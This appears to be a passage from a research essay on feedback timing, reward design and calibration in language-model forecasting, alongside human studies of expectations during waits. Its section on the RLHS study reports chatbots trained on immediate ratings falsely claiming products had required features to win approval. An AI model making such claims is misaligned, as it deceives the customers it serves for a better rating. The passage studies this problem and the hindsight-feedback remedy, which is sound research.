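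Ye and colleagues work out the general result for large groups. Suppose outcome k has probability q(k), and the rewards for the different attempts have a standard deviation of σ(k) when k happens. Training then moves the forecast toward q(k)/σ(k), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, instead of toward q(k). This is the same kind of distortion as in the earlier example of the forecaster who discounts later scores, with 1/σ(k) in place of the discount, although here it has nothing to do with time.

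Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and the model's attempts are all close to it. A small change d in the forecast changes the Brier score by about 0.4d if the event happens and by about 1.6d if it doesn't, so the rewards are four times as spread out after a No. The new target is

(0.8/0.4) / (0.8/0.4 + 0.2/1.6) = 2/2.125 ≈ 0.94.

When the attempts reach 0.94, the rewards are sixteen times as spread out after a No as after a Yes, and the target rises to about 0.985. In this calculation, the target keeps rising towards 1. If the true probability is below 0.5, the same process drives the forecasts towards 0.

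Switching to the log score doesn't help, because the ratio of the two spreads is p/(1 − p) for forecasts close to p under any smooth proper score. Proper scores make honest reporting the best strategy, so at an honest forecast the expected gain from a small change under one outcome must cancel the expected loss under the other.

Bereket and Leskovec showed the effect in a simple experiment. They simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of Yes, and trained a minimal model to choose a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. Standard GRPO drove every forecast to 0.01 or 0.99. The calibration error was 0.239, about what rounding evenly spread probabilities to the nearest extreme would produce. Without the division, the error was 0.002. Both versions picked the more likely side 75% of the time.

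Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B to predict real laboratory results: whether turning down one gene in a cell would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy was nearly the same, at 67% and 68%. Two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, also produced well-calibrated models. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the practical damage, because they used the version with the best validation score for the other methods but a late version of the standard GRPO model. That model's validation score had begun to fall early in training, which a developer might have noticed.

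The same thing happens with forecasts of world events. When Turtel and colleagues trained a model with standard GRPO in 2025, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least twenty times during a press appearance, the model reasoned that this was unlikely and answered 0.000. Without GRPO's division step, only 7.9% of forecasts were in the extreme ranges. Fewer extreme forecasts aren't necessarily better, since some Polymarket questions have near-certain answers. This version also sometimes produced Chinese or gibberish, and the researchers had to add penalties for such text when they trained on the larger set.

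Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with GLM-4.5-Air, using the Brier score as the reward in one pair of runs and the log score in another. In both pairs, the division made the probabilities steadily worse during training, while the share of correct top answers stayed about the same. It was mostly calibration that worsened: the model still assigned higher probabilities to more likely outcomes, but it exaggerated the differences. Ye and colleagues note that with more than two possible answers, the division could also flatten the probabilities or shift them between answers, although in their runs it made the probabilities too extreme.

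A developer who tracks only accuracy would miss this, because moving a forecast from 0.8 to 0.99 doesn't change which answer ranks first. If a model became overconfident after training on outcomes that arrived weeks late, the developer might also blame the delay when the cause was the division in the algorithm. Han and colleagues describe their method only as GRPO, so FutureWorld's models may have trained with the division. The models' calibration still improved, but eight days may have been too short for overconfidence to appear.

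A smaller change to the reward can also make it improper. The log score has no lower limit, so programs often treat any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. Ye and colleagues prove that a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.0005 then does slightly better by reporting 0, so the reward favors certainty about events that can happen.

### Better evidence, better calibration or less guessing

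A model's score could improve after training because it finds better evidence, judges the same evidence better, or has stopped overstating its confidence. In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the articles or headlines, so finding better evidence can't explain the improvement.

Ye and colleagues separated the first possibility from the other two. They saved the articles GLM-4.5-Air found before training and those it found after, then had several models forecast from each set without searching. The table gives the Brier scores.

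| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air after training | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

All four did better with the articles the trained model found, so it had learned to search better, but they improved by only 0.011 to 0.016. When both versions of GLM read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Roughly four fifths of the total improvement, from 0.702 to 0.628, came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

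The scores without articles are the best sign that training reduced premature guessing. Giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771 on these questions. The untrained model, given only the question, scored 0.801, so its guesses seem to have been worse than equal probabilities. After training it scored 0.765, about the same as equal probabilities. The difference between the two versions is statistically significant, though the difference between either version and equal probabilities may not be. The trained model may have learned to be less definite when it knew little, but it could also have learned which kinds of outcomes are common on Polymarket.

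Better calibration also explains a good part of the improvement in *Future-as-Label*. If the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies were the same in every bin, it would have contributed about 0.218² ≈ 0.047 to the first Brier score and 0.104² ≈ 0.011 to the second. The difference, 0.036, is about half of the total improvement of 0.068. For the seven-run model from 2025, the same rough calculation attributes only about a sixth of the improvement to calibration, so that model must have become better at telling which events were likelier. It trained and was tested on questions from the same platform, so it may have learned how often certain types of Polymarket question resolve to Yes.

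Training on outcomes can also teach a model to gather less evidence. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method, which supplies the articles during training and so never rewards the model for looking further before answering. When they let the trained model search for itself, it used its search and reading tools 8.3 times per forecast, down from 12.4 before training. Its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

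None of these experiments lets a model postpone its forecast until it has better evidence. In FutureWorld and the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, an attempt without a valid probability earned the same reward as a wrong forecast made with complete confidence. The results can therefore show whether a model became less overconfident, but not whether it would wait if it could.

After training on news events, OpenForecaster was also better calibrated on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and on two sets of exam questions, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Those questions already have settled answers, so the model probably learned to state its confidence more accurately in general, not just when forecasting.

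## Experiments that change when feedback arrives

A program can reward a forecast by looking up what happened, but developers also train chat assistants on people's opinions of their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters usually choose between two answers right after reading them, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. If the answer is advice, the rater has to guess how well it will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares training on these immediate ratings with training on ratings that a judge gives after seeing the result.

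### How an answer can mislead its judge

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot about a set whose resolution the shop doesn't list. Of such sets, 30% have 8K. Buying one that does is worth 1 to the customer, buying one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot claims the set has 8K, the customer is 95% sure that it does and buys it. If the chatbot admits it doesn't know, the customer buys nothing.

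| What the chatbot tells the customer | Value the customer expects as the conversation ends | Average value once the television arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The set has 8K | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 |
| The shop doesn't list the resolution | 0 | 0 |

The customer would rate the bluff higher at the end of the conversation, but the honest answer does better on average after delivery. The early rating is a forecast, and the customer bases it mostly on the answer being rated. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a model for raising hopes as well as for giving good advice.

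Liang and colleagues call the two quantities in the table the foresight value and the hindsight value. Both average the customer's utility over the possible states of the world, given a decision that depends on what the chatbot said. The foresight value weights those states by the customer's beliefs, which the chatbot can change. The hindsight value uses weights from a source the chatbot can't change, so a false claim can still cause a bad purchase but can't make that purchase look good.

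Waiting for real purchases would be slow, and bad advice could harm people, so the researchers use another language model, which they call a world model, to simulate what happens next. Its simulations may be wrong, but the chatbot can't influence the errors if the world model isn't given the conversation.

The judge also has to see far enough ahead, and the paper bounds the error from stopping after N steps. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the total values of two answers can differ by up to 10. The part of that difference that the judge misses is at most 0.9ᴺ⁺¹/0.1, which is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. N is how many steps ahead the judge sees, which is separate from how long the model waits for its rating.

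Lang and colleagues argued in 2024 that RLHF can reward deception when raters can't see everything an assistant does. The problem here remains even if a rater reads every word, because the consequences come after the rating.

### The shopping task

In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing between three products, such as televisions or dishwashers. The chatbot has each product's price and a description of eight features, some of which may be unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution.

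Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, plays the customer. It consults the chatbots of two shops, decides what to buy and then picks the shop whose service it found more satisfactory. Under immediate feedback, it picks the shop before learning anything about the purchase. Under "partial hindsight", it first learns whether the product it bought meets the requirement, and under "oracle hindsight", it first learns everything.

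Liang and colleagues trained two much smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 of these comparisons and tested them on 1,200 new cases. They used PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Versions of the task about restaurants and online courses gave similar results.

The customer's utility measures how good the advice was. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with the simulated customer's ratings on a scale from −1 to 1.

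| Training | Customer's rating | Customer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by Llama-2-7B itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, ratings rose during training while utility fell, until the customer would have done better to buy nothing. Hindsight feedback made the advice useful, although a utility of 0.18 is still far from 1. In the last row, a weak world model still produced a positive utility, which supports the claim that the world model needn't be very good. But it only had to simulate a simple result, whether a product has a feature.

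### What the models learned to claim

In one test, the customer asked which of three televisions had 8K resolution. The Llama-2 model trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that options A and C did, although it had the information it needed. The version trained with hindsight correctly answered that none of them did.

Another case is closer to a premature guess. The customer wanted a television that could play 3D films, and the description of the cheapest of the three options, at $953, didn't specify whether it could. After training on immediate ratings, Llama-3-8B claimed that all three could and recommended the cheapest. After hindsight training, it pointed out this gap and recommended a $1,475 set, the cheaper of the two that definitely played 3D films.

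Hindsight training didn't remove every reason to mislead. One customer asked for a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and the other at $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended the $950 model and said it was the only one that qualified. The customer's utility was 770/950, or about 0.81. The purchase still met the requirement, so a customer who learns only about the product they bought would have no reason to complain. To penalise this answer, the judge would also need information about the products the customer didn't buy.

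The effects went a little beyond shopping, the only subject of the training. On a set of tests for made-up facts, Llama-3-8B had an average accuracy of 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after hindsight training.

### Ratings from 200 people

A simulated customer might react differently from a real one, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. For each of ten shopping scenarios, the researchers randomly assigned ten people to each version of Llama-3-8B. Participants asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

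| Feedback used in training | Rating at once | Rating in hindsight | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The first ratings barely differed, so an evaluator who stopped there would have judged the two chatbots equally good. The second ratings differed by 1.06, a large gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. Asking people twice can't by itself explain the other chatbot's drop from 3.74 to 2.65, because the ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot didn't fall. The hindsight-trained chatbot's first ratings were also more informative, since they correlated with how good the purchase was, while the other chatbot's showed no significant correlation.

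The sample is smaller than it seems because the researchers had generated the chatbots' replies in advance. The hundred people who rated each chatbot were reacting to replies from only ten scenarios. The statistical tests show that these replies differed in quality, but they are weaker evidence of how the chatbots would do on other products. The study also took participants about five minutes, and they weren't spending their own money.

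A separate check compared the simulated customer with people. In each of ten scenarios, thirty people chose between two shops, and the simulated customer chose the same shop as the majority every time. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true agreement rate could still be about 70%.

### The judge learned more, but the model waited no longer

The experiment mainly changed the judge's information, which is one of the three things that delayed scoring can change. The scoring rule was a choice between two shops in both conditions. The simulated outcome came before the rating, so the model didn't have to wait weeks for feedback in either condition. The improvement is therefore good evidence for letting judges see consequences, but it doesn't show whether waiting itself has an effect.

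Simulation could shorten the wait for questions with distant outcomes, but the simulated outcome is itself a forecast. If an event has a 60% chance of happening but happens in 90% of the world model's simulations, training with the Brier score pushes the forecaster towards 90%. The forecaster learns the world model's overconfidence even though it has no incentive to deceive. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of events will need more adaptive simulation.

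These results come from one team and two models that are now far behind the leading ones. None of the 2026 training experiments described earlier repeats the comparison between a judge who has seen the outcome and one who hasn't, so it isn't clear how large the effect would be in a current model.

### People who expect their results soon

Keri Kettle and Gerald Häubl of the University of Alberta varied the timing of feedback more directly, in a study of students who had to give a four-minute talk for a course. Classmates rated each talk from 0 to 10, and the average became the grade. The researchers randomly assigned when each participant would receive the grade, from the same day to 17 days later, and told them before the talk. They also asked the students to predict their grades, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Motivation by Anticipation*.

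Time reports that the students who expected their grades soonest were at the 60th percentile on average, and those who expected the longest wait were at the 40th. If the grades follow a bell curve, that is a gap of at least half a standard deviation. Students who expected a quick result predicted low grades and did better than they expected, while those who expected a late one predicted high grades and did worse.

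This experiment kept the scoring rule the same and changed only the expected date of feedback, so it comes close to testing the effect of delay alone. Students who expected the longest wait made the most inflated predictions, which doesn't support the idea that delay discourages overconfidence. Students who expected a short wait were also inaccurate, because they underestimated themselves.

Of the 501 students in the course, 271 took part. The other 230 didn't learn in advance when their grades would come, and they averaged the 50th percentile whether the grades came early or late. National Geographic's *Quicker feedback for better performance* points out that the finding comes from a single experiment. The students who declined may have differed from the volunteers, although that doesn't affect the randomized comparison among the volunteers.

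### How predictions change during a wait

Other research follows the same people as their results approach. In experiments that Shepperd, Ouellette and Fernandez published in 1996, students predicted their score on an exam several times. Their predictions were too high weeks before the exam, more realistic after they had taken it, and lower than their actual scores as the professor handed back the papers.

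The first fall could reflect new information, because students know more about their performance after seeing the questions. The last fall is harder to explain that way, since they learned nothing about the exam while the professor was calling out names. The usual explanation is that people brace themselves for bad news. Shepperd and his co-authors also found that college seniors expected lower starting salaries than younger students did, but seniors may know more about the job market, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time.

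*The Causes and Consequences of Drifting Expectations* measured the change on a larger scale, with 625 university students in chemistry courses. The students predicted their grade within half an hour of each exam and again just before they saw the result, two to four days later. Predictions fell by an average of 2.74 points out of 100, though only 43% of them fell, while 45% stayed the same and 12% rose.

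A recent disappointment was the best predictor of a drop in a student's predicted grade. Students whose previous grade was 20 points below their expectations lowered their next prediction by about 2.4 points more than students whose grade matched their expectations. Lower expectations were also associated with a better mood in the first hour after a small disappointment. But students who had lowered their expectations made less accurate predictions for the next exam. The researchers conclude that bracing interferes with learning from mistakes. However, they didn't assign anyone to brace, so students who braced may have differed from the others in other ways.

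*No evidence for short-timescale temporal declines in expectations* (Bennett, 2022) tested for the same effect over a 12-second wait. Participants saw ten red and blue cards, some face down, and won points if a randomly chosen card had the right colour. In the first experiment, they reported how likely they thought they were to win, between 0 and 12 seconds before the result appeared. Their reports hardly changed with the time remaining. The estimated change was less than a tenth of a percentage point per second, and the uncertainty interval included zero.

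In the second experiment, people could accept a smaller, certain payment instead of waiting for the card. If they were losing hope, they should have accepted it more often as the result approached, but Bennett found no sign of this either. Each experiment began with 60 people, and the most anyone could win was a $2 bonus.

Bennett's results show that waiting doesn't automatically lower expectations, but they don't overturn earlier findings that it can. He cites a 2013 meta-analysis by Sweeny and Krizan, which suggests that expectations fall more over waits of days or weeks, and other researchers have found declines within 20 to 30 minutes. People may need longer to brace themselves, or a result that matters more to them. Participants in his task could also work out the odds from the cards, so it resembles a forecasting test more closely than an exam does.

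### Why a model may not react like a student

Kettle and Häubl's students could react to when their grades would arrive because they knew the date before they gave their talks. Classmates who didn't know the date did equally well whether the wait was short or long. Models in training usually lack this information too. If nothing in the prompt reveals when the score will arrive, the date can't influence the answer, and the score changes the model's weights only after the answer is finished.

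Emotion is another difference. In *The costs of optimism and the benefits of pessimism* (2010), students who predicted higher exam scores felt worse after learning their results, even allowing for how well they had done. That gives people a reason unrelated to accuracy to lower their predictions. Suppose a student believes the chance of an A is 0.7 and wants a good Brier score, but reporting p also brings disappointment worth λp if the student doesn't get the A. Reporting 0.7 − 0.15λ then gives the best expected result.

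If λ, the weight on disappointment, is 0.1 when the result is weeks away and 0.5 on the day it arrives, the best report falls from 0.685 to 0.625. The date matters here only because it changes λ. A model rewarded only by the Brier score has a λ of zero on every date, so a uniform delay doesn't change its best report.

The human experiments also measure optimism rather than premature guessing. A student who lowers an expected grade from 80 to 60 has become more pessimistic but may be just as certain, and if the evidence points to 80, the new prediction is worse. In the UK growth forecast, a model has no hopeful answer to move away from. If the human pattern did carry over to models, it would be an argument against delay, since people were most optimistic when the result was far away.

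### Telling a model when it will be scored

A model could react to the feedback date if its prompt mentioned it. People may hedge more in writing when someone is about to check their claims, and a model trained on that writing might imitate this. It might also respond to "we will mark your answer today" as it would to a test, by reasoning for longer or searching more carefully. Eliseev and Seleznev found that models' economic forecasts changed with the date in the prompt even when the figures stayed the same, so some reaction to the feedback date is plausible.

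To test whether the timing of feedback affects a model's answers, a researcher could give it the same questions and randomly tell it that its answers will be marked today, that they will be marked in a year, or nothing about marking. If a question asks whether something will happen by December and the model is told it will be scored tomorrow, it can infer that the outcome is already settled. Questions about existing facts, such as whether a patient has an infection, would avoid this problem.

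Any difference in the answers would show how the model responds to an instruction, not how training with delayed rewards changes it. Training with a proper score should gradually remove the difference, since the evidence supports the same probability whichever sentence the prompt contains. But the incentive to correct it would be weak. If the evidence supports 0.7 and the model reports 0.6 whenever the prompt says it will be scored today, its expected Brier score rises only from 0.21 to 0.22.

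A model can sometimes infer from a question's wording that feedback will arrive late, even if the prompt doesn't state the delay. For example, a forecast about 2034 can't receive its final score this year. If training uses only outcomes that arrive quickly, the model gets no direct practice on such questions, and its behavior on them will depend on what it has learned from questions that resolve sooner.

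### A test of lag alone

None of the experiments on language models described so far changes only the delay before feedback. FutureWorld had a real one-day delay but no comparison group that received the same rewards immediately. In the 25-year study of human forecasts, longer delays came with more distant events, which are harder to predict in any case. Someone may have run an experiment that varies only the delay, but without its results, any claim that the delay itself makes language models more cautious is a guess.

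To test the effect of delayed feedback, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same resolved questions, whose outcomes neither copy has seen, and score both with the same rule. One copy would receive each reward immediately, and the other would receive it 42 rounds of training later. Nobody would have to wait 42 days, because the delay that affects training is the number of updates between an answer and its reward.

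Researchers should compare the two copies both after the same number of rounds and after the same number of rewards. After the same number of rounds, the delayed copy will have learned from fewer outcomes, and it may still be overconfident for that reason alone. If the copies still differ in caution after the same number of rewards, the delay has had some further effect, perhaps because the rewards apply to answers from an outdated version of the model. Both copies should also be able to postpone an answer.

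The effect could be hard to detect. If one copy's forecasts were honest and the other's were all 0.1 too high, their expected Brier scores would differ by only 0.01, and the researchers would need up to about 800 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They would also need several copies in each group, because two models trained on the same schedule can still differ by chance.
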